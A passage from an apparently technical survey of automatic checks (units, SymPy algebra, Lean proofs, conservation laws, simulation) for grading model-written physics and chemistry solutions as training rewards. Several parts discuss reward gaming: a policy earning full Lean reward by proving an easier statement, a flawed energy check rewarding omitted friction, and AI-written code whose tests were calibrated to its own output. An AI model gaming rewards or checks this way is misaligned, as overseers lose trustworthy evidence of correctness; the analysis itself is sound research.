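Programmers have used unit checkers on scientific software for years, and their results give some idea of how common unit errors are. Allen cites a survey in which an automatic detector flagged at least one unit inconsistency in 11 percent of 213 open-source robotics systems. Allen also cites a check that found an error in the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a widely used weather simulator, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. So unit errors survive in code that many experts have used. However, the 11 percent figure doesn't give the detector's detection rate or false-alarm rate, and both would be needed to predict how a similar checker would behave as a reward.

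*Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) shows why false alarms are hard to count. It describes a tool that checks Fortran programs after someone has annotated some of the variables with units. With 28 annotations in a 693-line module of a weather model, the tool reported inconsistent units in several instances of an equation, but the cause was an undocumented conversion and "not a direct bug". Annotating the code also required documentation and knowledge of what the programmers had intended, so the process could be only partly automated. Physics problems are easier to annotate because their quantities usually come with units.

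### Unit rules in a search for formulas

The closest thing to a controlled test of unit rules in reinforcement learning comes from *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. Unit rules greatly shrink this search. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) gives the example of finding a velocity from a starting velocity v₀, a length x and a time t, using the operations +, / and cos. Of the 268 possible expressions with at most five symbols, only 6 have the right units.

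Their system, PhySO, trains a small recurrent neural network from scratch on each problem. The network writes formulas one symbol at a time, and the reward depends on how well each formula fits the data. Each update draws 10,000 formulas and reinforces the best 5 percent. Units enter in two places:

- A filter sets the probability of any symbol that would break the unit rules to zero. After "v₀ + x/", for example, the next part has to be a time.
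- The network receives the units of the neighbouring symbols and the unit that the next symbol needs.

Tenachi and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured how often the system recovered the exact formula. They used six equations from physics and astronomy, with five runs each on noise-free data.

| Setup | Exact formula recovered |
|---|---|
| Filter and unit information | 100% |
| Filter only | 63% |
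| Unit information only | 47% |
| Neither | 37% |
| Random symbols with the filter | 37% |
| Random symbols without the filter | 23% |

The filter helps on average, but it needs the unit information to work well. On one equation, for the density of dark matter around a galaxy, the filter alone cut recovery from 100 to 40 percent because it unnecessarily restricted a simple search. With only 30 runs per setup, the smaller differences in the table could be noise, but the gap between 37 and 100 percent is unlikely to be.

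On a larger benchmark of formulas, mostly from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, PhySO recovered 58.5 percent, compared with about 42 percent for an earlier reinforcement learning system that ignored units. This comparison is less controlled because the earlier system could try only half as many formulas and its score includes a few problems from another benchmark.

Udrescu and Tegmark use units differently. Their program, AI Feynman, combines the variables into dimensionless products before it searches for an equation, which often leaves fewer variables. It solved all 100 of its main test equations. Without the dimensional step it still solved most of them, but it failed on at least seven, including the relativistic energy formula mc²/√(1 − v²/c²). *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis* (2024) also reports that making the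 data dimensionless first helps.

Tenachi and colleagues point out that once every quantity is dimensionless, any quantity can be added to any other, so the unit rules no longer exclude anything. Similarly, if a language model's solution switches to dimensionless variables early, the unit check has almost nothing left to test.

PhySO also showed the limit set by the pi theorem when it searched for the energy of a moving particle. It found the classical formula ½mv², but its list of the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity instead kept the incorrect formula mv², which is shorter and also has the units of energy.

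### From formula search to language models

These results support using unit rules to guide a search, but they don't test them as a reward. PhySO's filter prevents the network from making unit errors, and its reward contains no unit term. None of the six setups let the network write formulas with unbalanced units and then penalised it for them, as a unit check in GRPO would. The nearest equivalent to PhySO's filter for a language model would be a program that interrupts the model when it writes a bad equation, like the one Elimelech and colleagues built for algebra.

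The language-model experiments described earlier don't isolate the effect of unit checks. Zi and colleagues test each step's unit together with its value. Dip and colleagues let the model choose among several kinds of check, and they used mathematics problems, in which most quantities have no units.

Checking units probably helps a language model less than it helped PhySO, because a language model has already been trained on many dimensionally consistent equations, whereas PhySO's network starts with no information about units. Once every solution in a GRPO group has consistent units, rewarding that consistency provides no training signal, though the check can still catch an occasional missing square root.

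## Checking algebra with symbolic software

A missing factor of 2 doesn't change a formula's units, but it means that one line of algebra no longer follows from the line before. A *computer algebra system* can check the algebra because it manipulates formulas as symbols. It can expand (a + b)² or differentiate sin x without numbers for the variables. Most of the checkers below use SymPy, a free system for the Python language that Ondřej Čertík started in 2005.

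### Subtract, simplify and look for zero

Suppose a solution states that T = 1/f, where T is the period of an oscillation and f its frequency, and then that fT = 1. The solver has multiplied both sides by f. A blog post, *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025), shows how a program can check this. It applies the claimed operation to each side of the first line, subtracts the matching side of the second line, and simplifies:

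- Left side: T × f − fT = 0
- Right side: (1/f) × f − 1 = 0

Both differences are zero, so the step passes. The same few lines of code can check any step that multiplies both sides by something. *Constructing scientific programs using SymPy* applies the idea to research software, using a computer to check each step from the derivation of the equations to the source code.

When a step solves an equation, the program can substitute the solution back in. Line 5 of the block solution solves line 4, ½kx² = mgh − μmgd, for x. Suppose the solver gets line 4 right but then writes version (c), x = √(mg(h − μd)/k). Substituting this into line 4 and subtracting the right side from the left gives

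½k × mg(h − μd)/k − mg(h − μd) = −½mg(h − μd).

For this block the difference is −2.45 J, so the step fails.

Version (d) uses h instead of d in the friction term. If the solver makes that mistake in line 3, line 4 becomes ½kx² = mgh − μmgh and line 5 becomes x = √(2mg(h − μh)/k). Substituting back gives exactly zero because line 5 follows from line 4, but line 4 describes a block that slides over 1.2 m of rough floor instead of 0.80 m. Versions (b) and (e) also pass if their mistakes are already in line 4.

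Whether the check catches a mistake therefore depends on where the solver makes it. If the solver of version (c) had written the spring's energy as kx² in line 4, correct algebra would have led to the same wrong formula for x, and the check would have missed the mistake. If the solver of version (d) had written line 4 correctly but miscopied d as h in line 5, the check would have caught it.

### When the difference does not simplify to zero

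The two sides of an equation can be equal even if the program fails to reduce their difference to zero. Simplification is not a rigorously defined operation, and the SymPy library's general-purpose simplification function relies on heuristics (*SymPy*, 2017). Some kinds of formula have a guaranteed test for equality. For example, expanding two polynomials and comparing their coefficients always shows whether they are equal.

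No method can work for all formulas. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved what is now called *Richardson's theorem*, that no algorithm can determine, for every expression in a certain class, whether it is zero for all values of its variable x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Better software can reduce the number of unsettled cases but can't eliminate them.

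A failure to simplify should therefore count as "unknown". *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a benchmark in quantum field theory, treats it that way and passes the answer to a language-model judge.

Many of the remaining cases can be settled by choosing a random value for each variable and evaluating the difference between the two sides. If the result is clearly nonzero at even one valid point, the two sides are not equal. If it is zero, they are probably equal, and for polynomials the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits the risk of a false accept. If the difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree D and the program draws each variable independently from N values, the probability that the polynomial is zero at the chosen point is at most D/N. With one variable, this is because a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so at most D of the N values can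 give zero.

For D = 10 and N = 1,000,000, the bound is 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. A second independent draw lowers it to one in 10 billion.

The lemma applies only to polynomials and exact arithmetic. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a program that tested only whole numbers would always wrongly identify it as zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, so the program must allow some tolerance. Repeating the test more times doesn't help with version (d), because its line 5 does follow from its line 4.

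A grader can also compare final answers numerically instead of symbolically. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the model writes its final formula as a Python function, and the grader runs both this function and the reference formula on physically meaningful inputs.

### Assumptions hidden in the algebra

SymPy accepts the step from T = 1/f to fT = 1 without checking that f is nonzero. The proof assistant Lean needs that condition, and the blog post adds it as an explicit hypothesis. The omission is harmless here, but the same omission allows a well-known false proof. Let a = b. Then a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b, so 2 = 1. A program that cancels a − b on each side will accept the division even though a − b is zero.

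Substituting back can also accept the wrong root. The formula x = −√(2mg(h − μd)/k) satisfies line 4 of the block solution as well, so the check would accept a compression of −0.157 m, which only the context rules out.

SymPy treats symbols as complex numbers by default, so it won't simplify √(t²) to t unless the user declares t positive. This default prevents false accepts but can cause false rejects. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kepler's third law, which a solver can write as T = 2π√(a³/GM) or as T = 2πa√(a/GM). The two forms agree because a, the size of an orbit, is positive. The paper's checker therefore tries only positive values. It accepts both forms of Kepler's law, but it would also accept √(v²) = v for a velocity that can be negative.

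Inverse functions often have several possible values, and software returns only one. A boundary where the returned value jumps is a *branch cut*. For example, a vector with components (−1, 1) points at 135°, but arctan(1/(−1)) returns −45°. A checker that tests only positive components will miss this error.

Solvers also write approximations as equalities. In a pendulum problem, "sin θ = θ" is a standard step for small swings, but at θ = 0.1 radians the two sides differ by about 0.17 percent, so a strict check rejects it. Loosening the tolerance enough to pass such steps would also pass some real errors. A better test is to expand the function as a series. SymPy gives sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, which confirms that θ is the leading term. Algebra alone can't determine whether the pendulum's swing is small enough to ignore the remaining terms.

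### A step checker for theoretical physics

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used SymPy to choose among a model's solutions. The model wrote 50 solutions to each of 36 graduate and research-level problems at three levels of difficulty. A program ran each final formula on five test inputs and kept one solution from every group with identical outputs. The same model then checked each remaining solution ten times, and they chose the one with the highest average score. If several tied, the model compared them in pairs.

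One checker, a plain judge, read the solution and decided whether it was correct. The other, a SymPy-augmented checker, split the solution into steps, wrote and ran a SymPy script for each calculation, compared the output with the solution's result, and then judged the solution as a whole. The table shows how many problems each method got right, including a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The developers have not published the sizes of these models.

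| Model and level | Problems | Plain judge | Majority vote | SymPy-augmented | Any of the 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
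| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Across all rows, the SymPy-augmented checker chose a correct solution in 48 of 86 cases, compared with 42 for the majority vote and 27 for the plain judge. Gao and colleagues emphasise the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 5, where accuracy rose from 29.3 percent for a single attempt to 54.5 percent. That is six of 11 problems, only two more than the majority vote. The advantage over the plain judge is more convincing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of SymPy, because the augmented checker also reviewed the solution step by step. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to both.

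At levels 4 and 5, the checker found an average of 8.2 steps per solution and ran a script for 83 percent of them. Still, 31 percent of problems needed the tie-breaker. The tied solutions gave different outputs on the test inputs, so at most one could be right and at least one wrong solution had reached the top score.

The scripts did catch some subtle errors. In a cosmology problem, one script recomputed an integral and showed that the solution was off by a factor of σ, the width of a distribution. SymPy could handle ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals, but it could only partly handle approximations and limits, and it couldn't handle general tensor calculations or path integrals. The checker treated "not applicable" as a failure, so it sometimes penalised correct steps that it couldn't verify. Newer tools may fill some of these gaps. *fieldsmith* (2026) extends the subtract-and-simplify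 test to tensors by first rewriting both sides with the same index structure.

### Comparing formulas with a reference solution

PRISM-Physics compares each formula in a model's solution with a reference solution instead of with the line before it. Zhao and colleagues took problems from a book of American PhD qualifying exams and used language models to turn each worked solution into a graph, with arrows from each formula to those that depend on it. A program extracts the formulas from the model's solution and looks for matches in the graph. Each match earns credit for that formula and every formula it depends on, and the score is the fraction of reference formulas credited.

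In the block problem, the reference formulas would be lines 2 to 5. Line 4 depends on lines 2 and 3, and line 5 depends on line 4.

| Solution | Lines credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/4 |
| (c), with the mistake in line 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3/4 |
| (b), with the mistake in line 4 | 2, 3 | 2/4 |
| (d), with the mistake in line 3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Invalid derivation that ends in the right formula for x | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/4 |

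Version (d) now loses credit because the reference contains the correct friction term. Version (e) would too, since the reference solution to its problem includes friction under the spring. The reference shows which physics to use, which an algebra check can't judge, but someone has to provide a worked solution for every problem.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the scoring rule, which gives a correct final formula credit for everything before it and doesn't penalize wrong formulas. Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that credits matched formulas and their prerequisites and nothing else. The proof assumes that reaching a formula justifies every formula it depends on, which is reasonable for an honest student. As a training reward, though, the score would miss much the same errors as an outcome reward.

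To compare two equations, the program first puts constants and units into a standard form, so that kQq/r² matches Qq/(4πε₀r²). It then picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the chosen variable. The solutions must agree to within one part in a million. The program reports a match after at least ten usable trials with no disagreement. If it can't get ten usable trials within 40 attempts, it reports a mismatch, which again treats an unknown result as a failure.

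Repeating the trials helps catch small differences that a single trial can miss. For example, x = A + Bt²δ and x = A + 2Bt²δ give nearly the same x when δ is about 10⁻⁸ and the other quantities are near 1. The solutions agree within the tolerance if the program solves for x or A, but not if it solves for B or t. The pair would pass a single trial about half the time and ten trials in a row about once in a thousand.

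Human experts graded 70 solutions from DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely different scores matched the experts' ranking of the solutions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. PRISM-Physics reached 0.346, against 0.294 for a language-model judge that marked solutions only right or wrong. Both figures are low, and with 70 solutions the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The program is known to fail on answers in words, on integrals and vectors that it misreads, and on formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem.

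GPT-5 got 29.4 percent of final answers right but earned 54.1 percent of the step credit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that step scores could provide a training signal on problems where right answers are rare, but they did not train a model this way. They also had a language model classify the first error in failed solutions. The most common types were wrong conditions or assumptions, algebra or computation mistakes, and wrong physical models. Checking each line against the previous one would mostly catch the algebra and computation mistakes.

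### Checking a whole derivation in Lean

Lean can check every step of a derivation, including conditions such as f ≠ 0. *Lean4Physics* (2025) presents Lean4PHYS, a set of 200 formal statements of university and competition problems, together with PhysLib, a library of units and physical laws. Models received each problem in words and in Lean, and had 16 attempts to write a proof that Lean accepted. The table shows the share of problems they proved with and without PhysLib in the prompt.

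| Model | Parameters | With PhysLib | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 40.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimina-Prover | 8 billion | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 8 billion | 6.5% | 1.5% |

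The three models with "Prover" in their names specialise in mathematical proofs. They scored highest without PhysLib, but adding it raised their scores by only 3 to 3.5 points, perhaps because they were poor at using unfamiliar definitions. Each of them proved four of the 34 hardest competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proved two. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can prove. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on physics proofs, with the reward based on whether Lean accepts the proof.

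Writing the formal statements takes a lot of expert time. The *Lean4Physics* team turned each question into a claim to prove, took the physical laws and starting conditions from a worked solution, and wrote them all in Lean. One expert formalised each statement and at least two others checked it, so 200 problems took at least 600 rounds of expert work.

Those experts also did much of the physics. One college problem gives an object's position as 3t² − 2t, in metres and seconds, and asks for its acceleration and initial velocity. The formal statement includes the law x = ½at² + v₀t as a hypothesis, so the model only has to match coefficients to find a = 6 m/s² and v₀ = −2 m/s. A competition problem about circular motion with friction supplies both the force balance and the resulting formulas for friction and the normal force.

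A formal version of the block problem would probably take ½kx² = mgh − μmgd as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis were version (d)'s equation instead, Lean would also accept a proof of version (d)'s formula for x.

Language models can write the statements with less effort, but the statements are less certain to preserve the physics. *FormalScience* (2026) describes translations that replace meaningful physics calculations with simple abstract arguments, which often prove trivial results. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that tell a model not to weaken a claim, choose definitions that make it vacuously true, or build the conclusion into a definition. According to the instructions, the most common failure of automatic formalisation is a statement that compiles but is wrong or trivial. They rank an unfinished proof of the right statement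 above a finished proof of an easier one. A reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof would reverse that ranking. If the policy wrote both the statement and the proof, it could earn full reward by choosing an easy statement, unless another check compared that statement with the original problem.

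## Checking conservation laws, limiting cases and other constraints

An algebra check misses version (b) if the wrong sign is already in line 4, but an energy check catches it because the spring would hold 6.86 J and the block started with only 5.88 J.

These checks compare a result with a physical law rather than with the previous line. The program computes quantities from the solver's result and rejects the step if one that should stay constant changes, if one exceeds its limit, or if the result lacks a symmetry that the problem has.

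### Energy in the block problem

The simplest energy check requires that ½kx² not exceed mgh. A stricter check adds the friction loss from line 3 of the solver's own work to ½kx² and requires the total to equal 5.88 J.

| Version | Energy in the spring | Friction loss in line 3 | Total | Bound | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.90 J | 0.98 J | 5.88 J | pass | pass |
| (a) | 0.12 J | 0.98 J | 1.10 J | pass | fail |
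| (b) | 6.86 J | 0.98 J | 7.84 J | fail | fail |
| (c) | 2.45 J | 0.98 J | 3.43 J | pass | fail |
| (d) | 4.41 J | 1.47 J | 5.88 J | pass | pass |
| (e) | 4.90 J | 0.98 J | 5.88 J | pass | pass |

The energy balance catches version (c) no matter where the solver lost the factor of 2, because the program uses its own formula for the energy in a spring. Version (d) passes because the solver overstates the friction loss and understates the spring's energy by the same amount. A program could catch this error by computing the friction loss independently, but it would then need to use d, not h, as the length of the rough patch, which amounts to solving the problem itself.

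### Atoms, charge and the null space

Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms. To check this, a program puts the number of atoms of each element in each substance into a matrix A. For propane burning in a limited supply of oxygen, which produces both carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, the matrix is:

| | C₃H₈ | O₂ | CO | CO₂ | H₂O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
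| Hydrogen | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The solver's coefficients form a vector ν, with negative numbers for substances the reaction consumes and positive numbers for those it produces. The equation balances if Aν = 0. *A Vector-Based Algorithm for Generating Complete Balanced Reaction Sets* (2025) uses this condition as its acceptance test and, for reactions with ions, also requires the charges to balance. Thorne (2011), in *An Innovative Approach to Balancing Chemical-Reaction Equations*, adds charge as another row of A, so that Aν = 0 checks charge too.

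The vectors that satisfy Aν = 0 make up the *null space* of A. Its dimension is the number of substances minus the number of independent rows. Chuang (2011), in *Convex Geometry and Stoichiometry*, explains what follows from that dimension. If it is zero, no set of coefficients balances the equation. If it is one, the balance is unique apart from an overall scale. One of Thorne's examples has six substances and five independent rows, so only one balance exists:

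6 KI + KClO₃ + 6 HCl → 3 I₂ + 3 H₂O + 7 KCl

Changing any single coefficient makes the check fail.

The propane matrix has five substances and three independent rows, so its null space has dimension two. Fixing the amount of propane still leaves one free number, a:

C₃H₈ + (5 − a/2) O₂ → a CO + (3 − a) CO₂ + 4 H₂O

Every value of a from 0 to 3 balances. If the problem states that each molecule of propane uses up 4.5 molecules of oxygen, then a = 1, but a solver who overlooks this and writes a = 2 still passes the check. The program also has to check signs. With a = 5, the atoms balance, but the reaction consumes carbon dioxide instead of producing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Balancing chemical equations* that such invalid solutions arise because adding two valid reactions gives a valid reaction, but subtracting one from the other may not.

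If each of the five coefficients is a whole number from 1 to 20, the check still excludes all but 15 of the 3.2 million combinations. But the 15 that balance describe ten different mixtures of gases. Without carbon monoxide, four combinations of the remaining coefficients balance, and all are multiples of the same equation.

A larger null space therefore lets more wrong answers pass. Unit checks are limited by the same linear algebra, since the n − r in the Buckingham pi theorem is the dimension of the null space of the matrix of unit exponents. In both cases, each independent constraint removes one dimension, and the check cannot distinguish between the answers that remain.

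### Quantum states, positivity and entropy

Quantum mechanics supplies constraints that apply to whole classes of problems:

- **Normalisation.** The squared magnitudes of a state's amplitudes are probabilities, so they must add up to 1.
- **Unit trace and positivity.** A *density matrix* describes a quantum state that may be partly uncertain. Its diagonal entries must add up to 1, and none of its eigenvalues can be negative.
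- **Hermitian operators.** The matrix for a measurable quantity such as energy must equal its own conjugate transpose, which guarantees that measurements give real numbers.
- **Unitary evolution.** The matrix U that carries an isolated system forward in time must satisfy U†U = I, where U† is the conjugate transpose of U. Otherwise total probability would not stay at 1.

Suppose a solver's density matrix for a two-level system has diagonal entries of 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.6. The trace is 1 and the matrix is Hermitian, but its eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, so the positivity check rejects it. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.4 when the correct value is 0.3, every check passes, because the constraints only confine the matrix's three free real numbers to a ball.

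Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, found one error that these checks would catch and one that they could miss. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce a graph from a published article on interacting electrons. In one setup, its program defined the electrons' movement wrongly and produced a non-Hermitian energy operator, which a Hermiticity check would catch. In another, it used the wrong number of particles. That program could satisfy every constraint in the list, because a state with the wrong number of electrons is still a valid quantum state. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *QuantumQA*, build checks on unitarity, positivity and trace into a reward model.

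Outside quantum mechanics, positivity rules out negative concentrations, masses and absolute temperatures. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a medical imaging program that assumed a CT scanner had covered 360° when it had covered only 180°. The reconstructed image violated positivity 5,326 times.

Entropy bounds can catch wrong answers that conserve energy. Suppose a kilogram of water at 350 K is in thermal contact with a kilogram at 300 K, and both are insulated from their surroundings. Final temperatures of 360 K and 290 K would conserve energy, but heat would have to flow from cold to hot, and total entropy would fall by about 24 J/K, violating the second law of thermodynamics. An answer of 330 K and 320 K passes both checks but is still wrong, because all the water settles at 325 K.

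### Limiting cases and relabelling

A limiting case is a setting in which the answer is already known. Without friction, the block compresses the spring by √(2mgh/k) = 0.171 m. Setting μ to zero in each formula exposes versions (a) and (c). Versions (b) and (d) pass because their mistakes are in the friction term, which becomes zero. Shrinking the rough patch's length d to zero also exposes version (d), whose formula still subtracts friction and gives 0.148 m. Version (b) passes both tests, and its error is the only one that the energy bound catches.

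When two weights hang over a light, frictionless pulley, the first accelerates downwards at g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). If m₁ is much larger than m₂, the first weight should fall almost freely, and the formula does approach g in this limit. The incorrect formula g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁ also approaches g, but it fails a symmetry test. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 should only reverse the sign of the acceleration, but in this formula it also changes the size. Another incorrect formula, g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), passes both tests, but when the first weight is twice the second it gives 0.60g instead of 0.33g.

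A special case can also be too easy to reveal an error. *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a language model working on exactly solvable quantum systems. The model sometimes extended equations for two particles to any number without checking that the method still applied. Numerical data exposed the mistake, which a test on two particles would presumably have missed.

### When a correct step fails

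A conservation check needs a boundary around the system. In version (e)'s problem, which also has friction under the spring, the correct answer puts 4.71 J in the spring, and friction dissipates 0.98 J on the patch and 0.19 J under the spring, for a total of 5.88 J. If the energy balance in the check also omits the friction under the spring, the program counts only 5.69 J in the correct solution and rejects it, but accepts version (e), which adds up to exactly 5.88 J. A reward based on this check would train the policy to ignore the friction under the spring.

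Thorne gives a chemical example, FeS₂ + HNO₃ → Fe₂(SO₄)₃ + NO + H₂SO₄, which has no balance because it leaves out water. Adding 4 H₂O to the products fixes it:

2 FeS₂ + 10 HNO₃ → Fe₂(SO₄)₃ + 10 NO + H₂SO₄ + 4 H₂O

Chemists often leave out water or a catalyst that any reader would assume. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) describes a system in which the model can only move electrons, so it can't create or destroy atoms. The starting list must therefore include every acid, base and catalyst that contributes atoms or charge, or the model can't write the correct mechanism. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chemists often skip obvious steps and that language models tend to write coarse ones. A strict check of each elementary step could reject both kinds of mechanism.

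Other false rejects come from applying a law to a quantity that isn't conserved. Kinetic energy falls when two colliding objects stick together, and a ball's momentum changes when it bounces off the floor, although the total momentum of the ball and the Earth is conserved. Physicists also use non-Hermitian operators to describe decaying particles. When it is unclear whether a law applies, the safest result to return is "not applicable". *CompleteRXN* (2026), which blocks a model from writing unbalanced reactions, switches the constraint off when it cannot count the atoms reliably.

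### Costs and sources of constraints

| Check | Cost | Who supplies the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy or momentum balance | A few multiplications | Someone who understands the problem lists the forms of energy and whatever enters or leaves |
| Atoms and charge | One small matrix product | A chemistry library counts atoms, but the solution must name every substance |
| Quantum constraints | Up to about n³ operations for an n × n matrix | The theory, once the program knows what each matrix represents |
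| Positivity and entropy | One comparison or short formula | The theory, plus a judgment that the system is isolated |
| Limiting case | One evaluation per limit | An expert, or the solution to a simpler problem |
| Relabelling | Two evaluations | Someone who recognises which objects are interchangeable |

Most of these checks take almost no computation, but the quantum checks can take a lot because the matrix dimension n doubles with every added two-level particle. A check on ten particles needs about a billion operations, and a full matrix for twenty has about a trillion entries.

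Supplying a constraint is usually harder than checking it. Relabelling is what software engineers call a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that connects a program's outputs for related inputs. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people usually guess such relations, extract them from data or crowdsource them, so the relations may themselves be wrong. In mathematical optimisation, symmetry and duality provide relations that can be proved. Physics problems often have provable symmetries too, but someone still has to notice when a symmetry doesn't hold, for example because one of the two weights rests on a slope and the labels are no longer interchangeable.

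These checks don't serve their purpose if the model derives the expected values from its own work. *spectroxide* (2026), a cosmology program written with AI help, had 375 tests calibrated to its own output, and all of them missed a systematic error. Models also often omit checks they have been told to make. When Su and colleagues required a boundary-condition check, GPT-5.2 included one in 74.8 percent of cases and GPT-5.1 in 63.0 percent, while the other 13 models stayed below 54 percent. These figures measure whether a check appears in the answer, not whether it would catch an error.

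### Tests on model-written science

A conservation check catches far more errors from some models than from others. In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) tested an 18-million-parameter model that writes the products of a reaction step as text. Only 31.4 percent of its predictions conserved atoms heavier than hydrogen, and only 14.3 percent also conserved protons and electrons, so a full check would reject about six in seven. The check appears to catch much less in the work of general-purpose language models. *oMeBench* (2025) attributes 7.3 percent of their errors on reaction mechanisms to violations of valence or charge, and 20.8 percent to skipped steps.

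Joung and colleagues also built a 7.2-million-parameter model that can only redistribute electrons among a fixed set of atoms, so it always conserves both. Its first guess at a full reaction pathway matched the recorded one 88.8 percent of the time, so a prediction that conserves atoms and electrons can evidently still get the chemistry wrong. The text-writing model's first guess matched 92.0 percent of the time, but the conserving model did better on single steps and when both could offer two or more guesses.

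Deng and colleagues tested a system that corrects model-written quantum simulations using three kinds of test with known outcomes: small cases that a computer can solve exactly, symmetries, and settings with a known formula. It completed more tasks than two simpler systems, but this part of the study covered only five tasks, and the system also used a human-written checklist and a test of numerical convergence. In the one case described in detail, the checklist revealed a wrong trap depth and a missing rescaling. The corrected program then passed all six physics tests, so those tests confirmed the repair but did not find the errors. The physics tests also take more computation than the arithmetic suggests, because a language model has to adapt the program to each one. Token use at this stage was mostly below half a million input and half a million output tokens per task.

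Yang reports a larger gain from a system that adds automated checks to model-written simulations. On 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists, the success rate rose from 53 to 89 percent. That comparison covers the entire system, which also checks whether the problem has a stable solution and whether the numerical method converges, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from checking physical constraints. Yang is the sole author and works for the company behind the system.

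Tests with planted errors give higher detection rates. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that automated tests and a language-model code review stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, including a flipped sign and a mix-up of degrees and radians. The eight models compared as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached the review. They falsely rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 controls, although most of the objections to the controls identified real weaknesses. These were general software checks rather than tests of conservation laws. Planted errors can also be unusually easy to find. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that an algebraic consistency check can detect a randomly flipped sign without any understanding of the physics, whereas subtle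 mistakes in physics often come from wrong assumptions about the system.

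## Checking claims by simulation

A simulation computes how a system behaves from moment to moment without using the solver's derivation. It can therefore expose a wrong assumption about the system as well as a slip in the algebra. To check the block problem, a program has to:

1. translate the problem into a scene with a ramp, a rough patch, a spring and a block
2. run the scene
3. read off the largest compression of the spring
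4. compare that number with the solver's answer, within a tolerance.

An accurate simulation gives 0.1565 m. For version (e), whose problem has friction under the spring, it gives 0.1535 m. The table shows how far each version's result is from the simulated value.

| Version | Error | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | pass | pass | pass |
| (a) | 84% | fail | fail | fail |
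| (b) | 18% | fail | fail | fail |
| (c) | 29% | fail | fail | fail |
| (d) | 5.1% | fail | fail | pass |
| (e) | 2.0% | fail | pass | pass |

At a 5 percent tolerance, version (d) narrowly fails, but it would pass if the solver rounded the answer to 0.15 m. Version (e) passes at any tolerance if the scene follows the solver's reading of the problem, because the simulation then also omits friction under the spring.

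*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models run experiments in the physics simulator MuJoCo, accepts answers within 5 percent of the true value, plus a small fixed allowance. A very tight tolerance would reject correct answers because of small errors in the simulation. The fixed allowance is needed when the true value is zero, such as the net force on an object at rest, because 5 percent of zero is zero.

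### Three sources of error

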